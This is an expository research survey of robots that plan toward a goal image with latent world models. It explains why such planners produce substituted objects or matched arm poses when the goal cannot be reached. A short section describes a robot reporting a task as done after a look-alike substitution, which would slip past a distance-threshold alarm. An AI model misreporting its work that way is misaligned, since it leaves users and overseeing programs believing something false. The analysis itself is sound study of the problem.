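# Look-alike scenes and substituted objects when a visual goal cannot be reached

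## How a picture serves as a robot's goal

A goal image is a picture of the state a robot should bring about, such as a cup standing on a plate. Some robots take such a picture as their only instruction. Their software predicts the outcomes of many possible movements, and the robot carries out the movement whose predicted outcome is closest to the picture. The method needs no reward signal or written description of the task, and a new picture is enough to set a new task. But if someone has taken the cup away, the robot still carries out whichever movement comes closest, and the resulting scene may look much like the goal even though the task is not done.

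### From images to distances

The comparison uses two neural networks, an encoder and a world model. The encoder turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Some encoders produce one embedding for the whole image, while others divide the image into small squares and produce an embedding for each, called a patch feature. The world model predicts the next embedding from the current embedding and an action. Researchers train it on recordings of a moving robot, adjusting the network until its prediction matches the embedding of the frame that actually followed. The recordings don't need to be labeled as successes or failures. Because the world model predicts embeddings, the computer doesn't have to generate a full image for every movement it considers.

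Write E for the encoder, P for the world model and aₜ for the action at step t. The calculation starts from the embedding of the current view, ẑ₀ = E(current view), and applies the world model again and again, each time to its own last prediction:

ẑₜ₊₁ = P(ẑₜ, aₜ)

After h steps it compares the result with the embedding of the goal image, g = E(goal image). The cost of the action sequence is

C = ‖ẑₕ − g‖²

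The latent distance is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in the two lists. It depends only on the predicted end state, not on the route. The formula has no term for the cup or for whether the cup is on the plate, so these facts affect the distance only to the extent that they change the numbers in the embedding.

### One planning cycle

The planner cannot try every action sequence, so it samples some. It usually uses the cross-entropy method, which draws random candidates, keeps the best and draws new ones near those. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) gives the settings for Push-T, a simulated task in which a small round pusher must move a T-shaped block into a given position. One cycle runs as follows.

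1. The encoder converts the current view and the goal image into embeddings.
2. The planner draws 300 action sequences from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance one. Each sequence has five steps, and each step bundles five movements of the pusher.
3. The world model predicts the final embedding for every sequence, and the planner computes the 300 costs.
4. The planner keeps the 30 cheapest sequences and replaces the mean and variance of its distribution with theirs.
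5. It draws 300 new sequences from the updated distribution and repeats the scoring, for up to 30 rounds, or 9,000 imagined sequences in all.
6. The pusher executes the mean of the last distribution. A new view comes in, and the cycle starts again.

Systems differ in how much of a plan they execute before replanning. Frequent replanning limits the damage from wrong predictions but takes more computing time. The search is not guaranteed to find the lowest-cost sequence, and it becomes harder to use as the number of action variables grows. No step in this cycle compares the lowest cost found with a threshold, so the planner returns its best sequence even when that cost is large.

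### Three systems

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses DINOv2, a pretrained general-purpose image network, as its encoder. The researchers froze DINOv2's weights and trained only the world model on top of its patch features. In simulation, the system reached the goal in 98 percent of trials in a maze, 96 percent in a two-room task with a door, 92 percent with a two-joint arm and 90 percent on Push-T. When the researchers replaced the patch features with DINOv2's single summary embedding, the maze result hardly changed, but success fell to 60 percent with the arm and 44 percent on Push-T. They attribute this to the single embedding losing spatial detail that manipulation requires. Even with patch features, success was 34 percent with block shapes absent from the training data.

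LeWorldModel instead compresses each image into one embedding of 192 numbers. Maes and colleagues trained its encoder and world model together from raw pixels. Such training can collapse, so that the encoder gives every image the same embedding. Prediction is then perfect, but every latent distance is zero. A second training term prevents this by pushing the embeddings toward a Gaussian distribution. The model has 15 million parameters and plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. It did better than DINO-WM on Push-T and the two-joint arm, but worse on the two-room task and slightly worse when a simulated arm had to move a cube.

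Maes and colleagues also tested LeWorldModel by altering recorded scenes midway and measuring the model's prediction error. The error rose sharply in all three environments when an object jumped to a random place. The rise was weaker and not statistically significant when an object abruptly changed colour. This only hints that a change of colour may affect these embeddings less than a change of place, because the test measured prediction error and not distance to a goal.

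V-JEPA 2-AC is the only one of the three with results on real robots. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained a video encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then froze it and trained a world model on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The planner minimizes the sum of absolute differences instead of squared ones. It scores 800 candidate actions in each of ten rounds, looks one action ahead and takes 16 seconds per action.

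| System | Encoder | Numbers per image | Latent distance | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | DINOv2, frozen | 75,264 (14 × 14 patches of 384) | squared | simulated tasks |
| LeWorldModel | trained with the world model | 192 | squared | simulated tasks |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | V-JEPA 2, frozen | 360,448 (16 × 16 patches of 1,408) | absolute | two real Franka arms |

Assran and colleagues ran the system on Franka arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. The arm always reached a pictured position in free space. It grasped a cup in 65 percent of trials and a box in 25 percent. Once either object was in the gripper, the arm moved it to a pictured position in 75 percent of trials. In pick-and-place, it succeeded in 80 percent of trials with the cup and 65 percent with the box. Octo, a network that imitates demonstrations, succeeded in 15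 percent with the cup and 10 percent with the box.

For grasping and carrying, the robot had a single goal image. For pick-and-place it had three in succession, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. The planner worked toward the first for four steps, the second for ten and the third for four. The extra images may partly explain why the robot scored higher on pick-and-place than on grasping, which is only one part of that task, though with ten trials per laboratory, chance could also account for much of the gap.

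### Goals that no action can reach

The simulated tests used attainable goals. Zhou and colleagues chose Push-T goals that the pusher could reach within 25 steps. Maes and colleagues took each start and its goal from the same recording, so at least one route between them existed. The success rates above are therefore weak evidence about performance on an infeasible goal, one whose pictured state no available sequence of actions can produce.

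Unreachable goals arise easily outside the laboratory. Someone may photograph a mug on a tray, but a colleague takes the mug away before the robot starts. Or the mug is still there, but a heavy box blocks the way to the tray. Edited or composed pictures can also show something physically impossible, such as a block hanging in mid-air, though photographs rarely do. A goal that takes two hundred actions to reach is still feasible, even if a planner that looks only five steps ahead never finds the way.

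Goal pictures can also come from image and video generators. Assran and colleagues say that people may find it more natural to state a goal in words than to supply a picture, and a generator can turn the words into a picture. However, the picture may show something that isn't possible in the robot's room.

*GHIL-Glue* (Hatch, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2024) examines two systems that work this way. SuSIE edits the current camera image into a picture of the scene twenty steps later, and UniPi generates a short video of the task. A separate control network, trained on robot recordings, then supplies the actions. Neither system runs the planning cycle described above, but both depend on pictures of states that nobody has observed. In CALVIN, a simulated benchmark, the test scene contained objects whose colours and shapes differed from those in training. SuSIE often drew these objects wrongly,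 and a robot arm cannot change a block's colour to match a picture. When a real robot was instructed to put sushi into a bowl, one generated picture contained a blue, bowl-like shape that was not on the table. In another batch of eight pictures, one showed the sushi going into the bowl and the rest showed it going into a drawer, which was feasible but was the wrong task.

GHIL-Glue has two parts. First, a classifier estimates whether moving from the current view to a generated picture would help carry out the instruction, and the system keeps the highest-rated of four to eight pictures. Second, the researchers trained the control network and the classifier by applying different random crops and colour shifts to the current view and the goal picture, so that both networks tolerate errors in generated pictures. On CALVIN, where a robot attempts five tasks in a row, the average number completed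 rose from 2.94 to 3.69 with SuSIE and from 1.02 to 1.56 with UniPi. On the real robot, successes with SuSIE rose from 65 to 84 out of 120, a relative gain of about 29 percent (the paper's text gives 23).

These gains do not show that the filter detects infeasible goals. With SuSIE, filtering alone raised the CALVIN average only from 2.94 to 2.96, so the improvement depended on the training for tolerance. The classifier ranks candidates by progress on the instruction. It does not check whether the robot can reach the pictured state, which Hatch and colleagues leave to future work. They also did not test whether a network that tolerates wrong colours in the goal is more likely to accept a wrong object.

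Generated video fails in more striking ways. In *Grounding Generated Videos in Feasible Plans via World Models*, Ziakas, Bar and Russo (2026) gave a video generator the first and last frames of simulated tasks and had it fill in the rest. In some videos the pusher jumped straight to its goal or passed through the T-shaped block, and in others the block changed shape. In the two-room task the agent sometimes appeared in two places in one frame. On Push-T with goals 25 steps away, a network that translated these videos directly into actions failed all 50 attempts.

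Their own method, GVP-WM, searches for a sequence of embeddings and actions that stays close to the video but is consistent with DINO-WM's predictions of what can follow each action. Success rose to 56 percent, but fell to 8 percent when the researchers forced the method to pass through the video's embeddings. Ordinary cross-entropy planning with no video reached 74 percent, so the invented frames did more harm than good even after correction. GVP-WM did better, at 80 percent, only after the researchers fine-tuned the video generator on 100 demonstrations. The final goal images in these trials were real and attainable, and only the frames in between were invented. The experiment therefore measures the harm from impossible intermediate frames rather than from an impossible goal.

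### Look-alike outcomes and two other failures

A look-alike outcome is a result that scores close to the goal image but isn't the state the image represents. It can take three forms, illustrated here with a picture of a red mug on a tray when the mug is missing. In an object substitution, a different object takes the place of the one wanted, as when the robot puts a red can on the tray. In a covered view, something hides the part of the scene that would reveal the difference, as when the arm stops between the camera and the empty tray. In a matched layout, the arm and the visible objects are roughly where the picture shows them, but the task is undone, as when the gripper hovers over the tray in the pictured pose but holds nothing.

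Two other failures call for different remedies from these. One is stalling, in which the robot stops far from a goal it could have reached. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Aim Short to Reach Far*, proved that this can happen even when every prediction is exact and every short search finds its optimum. Their example puts the possible states on the curve (s, s²) and the goal at s = 2. The squared distance to the goal is 18 at s = −1 and rises to 20 at s = 0, which lies on the way, before it falls to zero at the goal. One plan of five actions can raise s by at most 0.625, so every plan that moves ends farther from the goal than standing still, and the robot never leaves s = −1.

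The same thing happened when Liu and colleagues ran LeWorldModel on Push-T with recorded goals at least 100 actions away. Planning toward the final goal image failed in 125 of 128 trials, and in 100 of those the robot had nearly stopped making relevant movements by the end. When they replaced the final goal with a nearby image from a recorded route, 89 trials succeeded with the same world model, so the goals in those trials were feasible.

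The other failure is a wrong prediction. The world model predicts an embedding close to the goal's, but the robot's action has a different result, such as the fingers missing the rim of the cup. These errors build up as the model makes predictions from its own earlier predictions, and they occur even over a single step. For one reaching task, Assran and colleagues mapped the predicted embedding distance from the goal for different movements. The correct movement was 0.1 along one axis, but the predicted distance was smallest near 0.05. A new camera image usually reveals such an error, because its embedding is farther from the goal's than predicted, and the next planning cycle can correct course. A new image does not reveal a look-alike outcome, because its embedding is also close to the goal's.

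## What the planner does when no action reaches the picture

### The nearest reachable state

After a colleague takes the mug away, the planner can still measure the distance between the embedding of the goal image and the embedding of each state the robot can reach. It returns the actions that lead to the closest state, even if its distance from the goal is not zero.

Write R for the reachable set, meaning all the states that some available sequence of actions can produce from the present one within the time allowed. With exact predictions and a complete search, the planner steers toward the minimizer

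s* = argmin ‖E(s) − g‖², taken over all s in R

where E(s) is the embedding of what the camera sees in state s. The residual distance is the cost that remains there:

d* = ‖E(s*) − g‖²

If the planner chooses from a finite list of candidates, a minimizer always exists, though two states may tie. With continuous actions, a minimizer exists as long as the actions have fixed limits and a small change in the action makes only a small change in the embedding. An infeasible goal usually raises d* but doesn't change the rest of the calculation. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) says of the cross-entropy search that "nothing but the latent distance decides the ranking".

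The residual distance d* is only a weak indicator of whether a goal is feasible. It can be positive even when the robot reaches the goal, for example if the daylight has changed since someone took the photograph. It can also be zero when the goal is infeasible. If the requested mug is missing and the robot puts someone else's identical mug on the tray, the picture and its embedding are the same as if it had used the right one.

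Feasibility also depends on where the robot starts and how long it has. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, call a target feasible within τ steps if the agent has a probability above zero of reaching it in that time. They distinguish targets that correspond to no state of the environment, such as a block hanging in mid-air, from real states that the agent cannot reach from its present one. In their grid game, an agent that has picked up a sword can never drop it, so it can no longer reach any state without the sword. A goal can also be infeasible temporarily, as when it requires a mug that has left the room and may come back. Zhao and colleagues observe that many planning methods assume their targets are reachable. They add a separate network that learns how many steps it takes to reach a target and rejects targets that the agent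 is unlikely to reach. The planning cycle described above has no such component.

### Exact predictions do not remove the problem

If the world model is perfect, every predicted embedding equals the one the camera would deliver, and the planner compares the goal only with true outcomes. No action produces the pictured state, so the planner returns s*. A perfect model prevents the failures in which the fingers miss the cup, so when the goal is infeasible, the robot produces the look-alike outcome more reliably.

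A poor model can also lead the planner to pursue outcomes the robot cannot reach. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) describes shortcuts in the embedding space, where a predicted outcome lies close to the goal but the robot cannot get there within its budget of actions. The planner then searches a set of predicted outcomes that is larger than R. Better prediction should shrink that set toward R, but R would still contain no outcome with the missing mug.

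Several experiments with feasible goals support the broader claim that the score alone can cause failure. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) replaced the learned model with the actual simulator on sixteen simulated manipulation tasks and scored candidates by the true distances of the hand and the objects from their target positions. A planner that looked five steps ahead succeeded 92 percent of the time when targets were five steps away and 41 percent when they were twenty steps away. With the learned model, it succeeded 40 percent of the time at twenty steps, so bad prediction caused almost none of the failures at that range. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports another test with exact dynamics, in which a planner that scored candidates by image distance solved none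 of the 72 episodes that required it to move an object.

Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, changed only the planner's cost, using a reproduction of LeWorldModel on the two-room task with goals a hundred steps away. Latent distance rose with true distance at first, leveled off at about 80 units and fell slightly beyond 120, so a plan could lower its cost by moving the agent away from the goal. A simple linear readout still recovered the agent's position from the same embeddings almost perfectly. Singh then trained a small network to estimate how many steps separate two images and used its output as the cost. Success rose from 26 to 98 percent with the encoder and world model unchanged. On the original LeWorldModel weights, the same kind of cost raised success only from 14 to 34 percent, while using the distance between decoded positions as the cost raised it to 70 percent.

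The repair would not necessarily help with a missing mug. The two images in each of Singh's training pairs came from the same recording, so a route always existed between them. The network was never trained on an unreachable goal, and it returns a finite number of steps for any pair of images. A planner that minimizes that number still settles on a nearest state, using a different measure of nearness.

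### A red mug, a blue mug and an apple

To see which state the planner chooses, suppose the goal image shows a red mug on a coaster, but the mug is gone. Suppose also that an empty spot adds 4 to the squared distance, a missing or wrong colour adds 2, and a missing or wrong shape adds 1. These numbers are invented, but a real list of features could produce them. Presence could be a single number, 2 for an object and 0 for none. Colour could be three numbers, with (1, 0, 0) for red, (0, 1, 0) for blue and (0, 0, 1) for no colour, so that any two differ by a squared distance of 2. Shape could be encoded in the same way, but scaled down so that any two differ by a squared distance of 1.

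An empty coaster lacks the object, the colour and the shape, so its distance from the goal picture is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. If the robot can fetch a blue mug from outside the frame, only the colour is wrong and the distance is 2. A red apple from outside the frame has the right colour but the wrong shape, for a distance of 1. The apple on the coaster is therefore the closest match. A blue ball would have a distance of 3, which is still closer than the empty coaster.

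The result changes if the goal image shows the apple at the back of the table, where it is now. Moving it to the coaster still leaves a mismatch of 1 there, but it also leaves the back of the table empty, which adds a mismatch of 7. The total mismatch is then 8, compared with 7 for doing nothing, so the planner leaves the apple where it is.

The opposite happens if someone put the apple on the table after taking the photograph. The goal image shows bare wood where the apple now lies. Squared distance is symmetrical, so an extra object adds as much to the total as a missing one. Doing nothing leaves an error of 7 at the coaster and 7 at the stray apple. Moving the apple to the coaster removes all of the error where the apple was and most of the error at the coaster.

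| Where the apple is now | Do nothing | Put the apple on the coaster |
|---|---|---|
| outside the frame | 7 | 1 |
| in the frame, and the goal image shows it there | 7 | 8 |
| in the frame, but the goal image shows bare table there | 14 | 1 |

The rule follows by subtraction. Let G be the cost of the gap, m the mismatch between the substitute and the missing object, and h the change in cost at the place the substitute leaves. Let B stand for everything else in the scene, which is the same either way. Doing nothing costs B + G and substituting costs B + m + h. Substitution pays when

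G > m + h

or, in words, when the gap costs more than the mismatch of the substitute plus the hole it leaves. For the apple, h is 0 if it comes from outside the frame, 7 if the goal image shows it in place and −7 if the goal image shows bare table. The robot could also push the stray apple off the table, but that would leave the coaster empty at a cost of 7, so the coaster is still the cheaper place for it.

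The rule assumes that the distances contributed by different places add up. This is roughly right for patch features, because the total distance is a sum over patches, although each patch's embedding also depends on the rest of the image. With a single embedding of the whole picture, m and h can interact, so the only safe way to compare two outcomes is to encode both.

### Different weights, different winners

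The planner chooses the apple over the blue mug only because the penalty for the wrong colour is larger than the penalty for the wrong shape. If the two penalties were swapped, the blue mug would have a penalty of 1 and the apple 2, so the planner would choose the mug. If they were equal, the two outcomes would tie and the choice would depend on the search's random draws.

Lowering the penalty for an empty spot does not make the planner leave the coaster empty. Even with that penalty at zero, the missing colour and shape still cost 3, while the apple costs 1. The planner chooses the empty coaster only if a wrong feature can cost more than a missing one. That happens if the encoder places red and blue on opposite sides of "no colour". With red at √2, no colour at 0 and blue at −√2, a missing colour still costs 2, but a wrong one costs (2√2)² = 8. The blue mug then costs 8 and the bare coaster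 7, so the robot leaves the coaster empty if no apple is available.

Size in the image also matters, because an object at the back of the table covers fewer patches than one near the camera. If this halves the penalty for the hole where the apple was, from 7 to 3.5, the total penalty for moving the apple is 4.5, which is less than the 7 for leaving it. The planner then moves the apple to the coaster, although it left it in place in the earlier calculation. Any reduction of more than a seventh in the hole's penalty has the same effect.

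An image encoder's training determines how much each kind of difference between scenes adds to the measured distance, and Sakib and colleagues measured cases in which a small shift of the robot's hand adds more than a misplaced object. Researchers can change these weights after training. In *Latent Projection for Latent Planning*, Jang and Ryoo (2026) kept LeWorldModel's encoder and world model fixed and measured distance only along selected directions of the 192-number embedding, giving those directions full weight and the others none. They fitted a linear rule that predicts how embeddings change over time and selected the directions in which that rule leaves the least uncertainty. In maze-like navigation tasks, success rose by up to 54.7 percentage points in a setting where the planner looked ten steps ahead. Push-T needed all the directions, and in two other tasks with simulated arms,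 the selected directions did no better than randomly chosen ones.

Those goals were feasible, so the experiment shows that weights affect success but does not show which substitute the planner would choose. In the mug example, if the distance drops the direction for colour, the blue mug counts as a perfect match.

### Why a search may miss the best look-alike

The minimizer s* is the best outcome in the whole reachable set, but an actual planner examines only a few thousand short action sequences and may not find it.

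A planner can stall when fetching a substitute takes more steps than it looks ahead. Suppose the goal image also shows the arm parked beside the coaster, and the arm's absence from the frame adds 3 to the cost. Fetching the apple from a shelf takes forty steps. The cost starts at 7, rises to 10 while the arm is out of view, and falls to 1 when the apple is on the coaster. A planner that looks five steps ahead finds only the rise from 7 to 10, so it keeps the arm parked. Liu and colleagues proved that this stalling can occur with feasible goals, and it applies equally to a substitute that the robot has to fetch. Searching more at the same range does not help much. In four simulated tasks, Liu and colleagues found that two rounds of cross-entropy search toward a nearby intermediate image succeeded more often than thirty rounds toward the final one.

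Predicting further ahead helps the planner reach distant goals. In tests by Alrasheed and colleagues, it succeeded 30 percent of the time with short predictions and repeated replanning, and 47 percent when its predictions extended as far as the goal. Enlarging the world model 81-fold did not extend the range at which a five-step planner could rank actions reliably. These results suggest, though the experiments did not test it, that when a goal is infeasible, better planning may turn some harmless stalls into substitutions, because a planner that can find more distant goals can also find more distant substitutes.

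Another obstacle is that the world model must predict the arm returning with the apple before the planner can choose to fetch it. The model predicts from the current embedding, or from a few recent ones. An apple that has never been in view is not encoded in them, so the model has no basis for predicting that the arm will come back with it. The apple on the shelf is therefore in the true reachable set but hardly ever in the imagined one. Substitution is probably most likely with the stray apple in the last row of the table, because the robot can see it, it lies near the coaster, and the goal image does not give it a separate position.

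Random sampling narrows the search further. Grasping an object takes a particular order of movements, such as lowering the arm before closing the fingers, and few sequences drawn from a Gaussian distribution follow that order. The planner may more easily find a sequence that knocks an object onto the coaster than one that picks it up. So the robot can produce a mediocre look-alike, or no change at all, even when a convincing one would score better.

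### When the nearest match is the right answer

Control engineers deliberately build systems that move to the nearest reachable state when the target is out of reach. These systems use model predictive control, which follows much the same cycle as the image planner. The operator supplies a setpoint, such as a temperature, instead of a picture, and the equipment may be unable to hold that setpoint.

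In the classical version, an unreachable setpoint can leave the calculation without any valid solution. Krupa, Köhler and colleagues (2024), in *Model predictive control for tracking using artificial references*, explain how a later version avoids this. The controller chooses a second, artificial setpoint from those the system can hold. It steers the system toward the artificial setpoint and adds a cost for the difference between that and the one requested. If the request is reachable, the system converges to it. Otherwise it converges to

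y° = argmin V(y − r), taken over all reachable setpoints y

where r is the request and V the cost of missing it. This has the same form as the formula for s*. A heating system that can hold at most 21 degrees goes to about 21 when someone asks for 23, which is surely better than switching itself off.

The guarantee rests on conditions that image planning lacks. Krupa and colleagues assume, in the basic version, a known linear model, known limits on states and inputs, and a convex cost with a single minimum. In *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025), the system goes to the closest admissible steady state "as measured by the matrices T and S", and the engineer chooses the weights in those matrices. Reaching 21 degrees also gives the user part of what they asked for, because it lies between the present temperature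 and the one requested. An apple on the coaster brings someone who wants a drink no closer to having a mug.

DISCERN, which Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues presented in *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* (2018), comes closest to a weighting for pictures that fits what the robot can do. It learns a policy, a network that turns the current image and a goal image directly into actions, without a world model or planning. Together with the policy, it learns a reward that measures whether the goal has been reached. The reward is meant to depend on the parts of the scene that the agent can control, so that a goal image with uncontrollable details still gives useful guidance.

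Training works like a guessing game. The policy receives a goal image drawn from the agent's past observations and acts for a fixed number of steps. A second network, the teacher, sees only the final image and has to pick out the goal from a set that also contains four decoys. It compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, and assigns the true goal the probability

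q = exp(β·c₀) / [exp(β·c₀) + exp(β·c₁) + … + exp(β·c₄)]

where c₀ is the final image's similarity to the goal, c₁ to c₄ are its similarities to the decoys, and β is 5. Training adjusts the teacher's embedding to raise log q. The policy's reward is c₀, or zero if c₀ is negative.

In the submarine game Seaquest, the goal image may show the submarine at the top left and some fish at the right. By the end of an attempt the fish have swum elsewhere, whatever the agent did, so including their positions in the embedding doesn't help the teacher identify which goal the policy received. Once the policy has some control over the submarine, the submarine's position becomes useful for this, and the embedding comes to represent it more strongly. This in turn rewards the policy for placing the submarine accurately.

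Warde-Farley and colleagues counted an Atari goal as reached if the player's figure ended within 10 percent of the playable area from its position in the goal image. DISCERN reached a large share of goals in Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge. In Seaquest, it matched the submarine and ignored the fish. Three alternatives did not reliably reach goals in either game. One used pixel distance, another used the similarity of embeddings trained for reconstruction, and the third used the output of a network trained to distinguish goal images from final ones. When the researchers removed the learned reward and trained only on goals relabeled after the fact, DISCERN reached 12 percent of goals in Seaquest, about as many as random play.

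Results were more mixed in simulated control tasks, where DISCERN did better than the alternatives on several tasks but not all. When balancing a pole on a cart, it matched the cart's position but not the pole's angle. On a task with a finger and a freely spinning piece, it matched the finger but not the piece. No method reached more than a negligible share of goals with a simulated manipulator arm. In a three-dimensional maze, DISCERN matched where the walls and horizon appeared in the image, but not the agent's location or viewpoint.

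The pole is the revealing case for robots because, unlike the fish, it responds to the agent's actions, though only indirectly and with difficulty. DISCERN therefore ignored something the agent had not learned to control, as well as things it could not control. A robot trained this way might learn to match the arm's pose before it learns to move mugs, and then receive a high reward for the right pose beside an empty coaster. If it has learned to move mugs, their appearance probably counts in the reward, and an apple might again earn part of it. Warde-Farley and colleagues tested neither situation.

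Fournier, Colas and colleagues (2019), in *CLIC*, argue for changing the goal instead. A goal that fixes the state of every object is impossible as soon as one of the objects cannot be controlled, and it forces the agent to arrange things nobody asked about. They attach a weight to each object and give the agent a reward of

0 if |w · (g − s)| ≤ ε, and −1 otherwise

where s lists the current states of the objects, g the desired ones, w the weights and ε a tolerance. An object with weight zero can be in any state. In the terms of Zhao and colleagues, the target becomes a set of states instead of a single one, and such a set is feasible if at least one of its members is. As written, the formula would let errors in opposite directions cancel if two objects both had weight. Fournier and colleagues tested only goals with a single weighted object, for which this cannot happen.

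The experiments used 11-by-11 grid worlds with six objects. To change an object's state, the agent had to visit certain squares in the right order and act on each. A second program, Bob, could operate all six objects and gave unlabeled demonstrations. In some versions, the agent could operate only three objects or one. CLIC tracked its success rate with each object over a window of 100 attempts and mostly practiced those whose rate was changing. When some objects were beyond its control, it learned the others faster than an agent that chose objects at random. When it could control all six, it did no better than random choice if the objects were independent and equally difficult. If each harder object required all the steps of the easier ones, CLIC learned more and faster than random choice, because it stopped imitating Bob on objects it had already mastered.

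With all the weight on the mug, every outcome without the mug receives −1, so moving the apple gains nothing. This removes the incentive to substitute, but it depends on an assumption that Fournier and colleagues state. They assume the agent receives a list of separate objects and their states, which prevents it from confusing an apple with a mug but which a camera does not supply. Naming fewer objects also does not make the goal feasible when the mug is missing, since every state in the goal set contains the mug.

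### Service and deception

The same approximation can serve one person and fail another. Someone who wants tea can use the blue mug, at a latent distance of 2 from the goal, but not the apple, at a distance of 1. A photographer who wants a spot of red in the composition may prefer the apple. Both people could supply the same goal image, and the latent distance doesn't reflect their different purposes. An approximation helps when the remaining difference concerns something the user doesn't care about, such as the fish, or when getting closer has value in itself, as with the heating. If the difference defeats the purpose of the request, a smaller distance doesn't help.

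The same question arises when the goal is a written instruction. *InstructMove* (2026) includes instructions that name an object absent from the scene and records whether the robot's control network reaches for or lifts anything. The network frequently grasped something. *InstructMove* says such actions "should not count as success", however competently the robot performs the grasp. The network was following a learned habit of grasping, whereas the planner minimizes a distance to a picture, but the result is just as bad for a person who asked for the missing object.

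Whether the result deceives also depends on what the user is told. A heating system that displays both the requested and the actual temperature is open about the approximation, as is a robot that puts a blue mug on the coaster and reports that it couldn't find the red one. If the robot reports the task as done, the user will believe something false, even if the software has no intention to deceive. The user may be unable to see the mug, either because they are in another room or because the user is a second program that reads only the final distance.

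In the mug example, that distance would hide the failure when the robot substitutes an apple. An empty coaster leaves a residual of 7, but putting the apple there lowers it to 1. An alarm set at 3 would therefore go off for the robot that did nothing but not for the one that used the apple.

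## Matching the arm and the layout while the task stays undone

The mug example weighted every part of the image equally and mostly left out the robot. In a real camera view, the arm is usually the largest thing that moves, so a planner can greatly reduce the latent distance by putting the arm where the goal image shows it, even if the object has not moved. This produces a matched layout, which, unlike a substitution, needs no second object.

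With patch features, the total distance is the sum of the distances for all the patches, so each part of the scene contributes the number of patches it changes times the average change per patch. Suppose a wrongly placed arm changes 60 patches and a misplaced mug changes 8, four where it stands and four where it should stand. If every changed patch adds 1, correcting the arm reduces the distance by 60 and correcting the mug reduces it by 8. The mug would matter as much as the arm only if each of its patches changed 7.5 times as strongly. Moving the arm toward its pictured pose also reduces the distance immediately, while reaching for the mug doesn't reduce it until the mug moves.

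Researchers encountered this problem before they used today's learned world models for planning. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Know Thyself* that a cost based on pixel differences weights large objects more than small ones, so the planner often matches the robot's position and ignores the object it should move. They followed one trajectory toward its goal and found that the pixel cost did not fall along the way. *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (2018) shows similar behaviour with pixel distance and with the embedding of an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input. In both cases the planner tried to match the arm's position in a picture of success instead of doing the task. According to *Vision-Language Model Predictive Control for Manipulation Planning and Trajectory Generation* (2025), when a robot has to carry an object from A to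 B, a pixel cost usually sends the arm straight to B without fetching the object first.

### Moving the arm and the object separately

A pretrained encoder might remove the problem, since it responds to more than raw colour. Sakib and colleagues tested this in Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In eleven tasks they placed the arm and the object independently of each other, in 30 configurations per task. They did this with inverse kinematics, which calculates the joint angles that bring the hand to a chosen point. They then computed a ratio, which they call the exchange rate:

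(distance added by moving only the hand 5 cm) / (distance added by leaving only the object off target by the task's success threshold)

When the ratio is above 1, the planner gains more by correcting a 5 cm error in the hand's position than by finishing the task. In the nine of eleven tasks that involve an object, the ratio ranged from 6.3 to 35 with raw pixels, and from roughly 2 to 14 with DINOv2, V-JEPA 2 and SigLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions. CLIP, another encoder of that type, gave 1.0 on the plate-sliding task and between 1.9 and 16 on the other eight. The learned encoders therefore reduce the imbalance but don't remove it. A hand shift smaller than 5 cm would give smaller ratios.

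In pairs of real start and goal frames, the patches showing the robot filled about half the image but accounted for 72 to 79 percent of the squared distance. If the robot filled exactly half, each of its patches would contribute, on average, about three times as much as a patch elsewhere. Much of this difference may arise because the arm moved while most of the background stayed still.

The same frozen DINOv2 features still contained the object's position. A linear readout recovered it with an error of 0.14 to 0.77 times the success threshold, depending on the task. That is accurate enough to tell whether the task is done, but the planner uses the summed distance instead of this readout.

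### Planning with perfect predictions

The placement test measures only how the distance weights a scene. To test how those weights affect planning, Sakib and colleagues ran the released planner of JEPA-WM, a world model that predicts DINOv2 patch features. They replaced its predictions with a copy of the simulator, so each candidate's final image was exactly the one the robot would have produced. They ran 12 episodes of each of the six object tasks: pressing a button, pushing an object, opening a drawer, sliding a plate, opening a faucet and opening a window.

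The planner solved none of these 72 episodes, but it did well on two control tasks where matching the arm was apparently enough. In one, it reached a point near a wall in 96 percent of episodes, and the hand's position is the whole goal. In the other, it closed a drawer in every episode, and moving the hand to its pictured position probably also pushes the drawer shut.

The researchers then tried other costs, still with perfect predictions. The table gives success in percent.

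| What the planner minimized | Six object tasks | Closing a drawer | Reaching near a wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| image distance to the final goal | 0 | 100 | 96 |
| learned estimate of the time to the goal | 0 | 100 | 42 |
| learned measure of progress with the object | 68 | 100 | 83 |
| image distance to a recorded frame 20 steps ahead | 90 | not run | not run |

The time estimate failed because the arm's travel still dominated it. The measure of progress, which was trained on states that the planner itself had visited, did better. It scores the distance from hand to object before contact and from object to target afterwards. But when the researchers put the learned world model back in place of the simulator, success fell almost to zero because the model's predictions did not capture fine contact. A robot in these tasks therefore needs better predictions as well as a better planning objective.

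The last row of the table keeps the original image distance and changes only the target. Aiming at the frame 20 steps ahead in a recorded demonstration solved 65 of the 72 episodes, including half of the pushing ones. In a recording, the arm and the object move together, so a robot that copies the arm's next pose tends to move the object as well. The final picture does not show how the arm must move to bring the object along. Sakib and colleagues took the frames from a demonstration of the same episode they were testing, which a usable method would not have, so 65 of 72 is an upper limit.

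Their usable method, Graph Anchors, takes its nearby targets from the world model's training recordings. It stores every fifth frame, then links consecutive frames within a recording and frames from different recordings whose embeddings are close. It finds the shortest chain of links to the goal and aims at a frame a few links ahead. On Push-T with goals 150 steps away, LeWorldModel alone succeeded 5 percent of the time and often parked the pusher while leaving the block behind. Aiming six links ahead raised the success rate to 30 percent.

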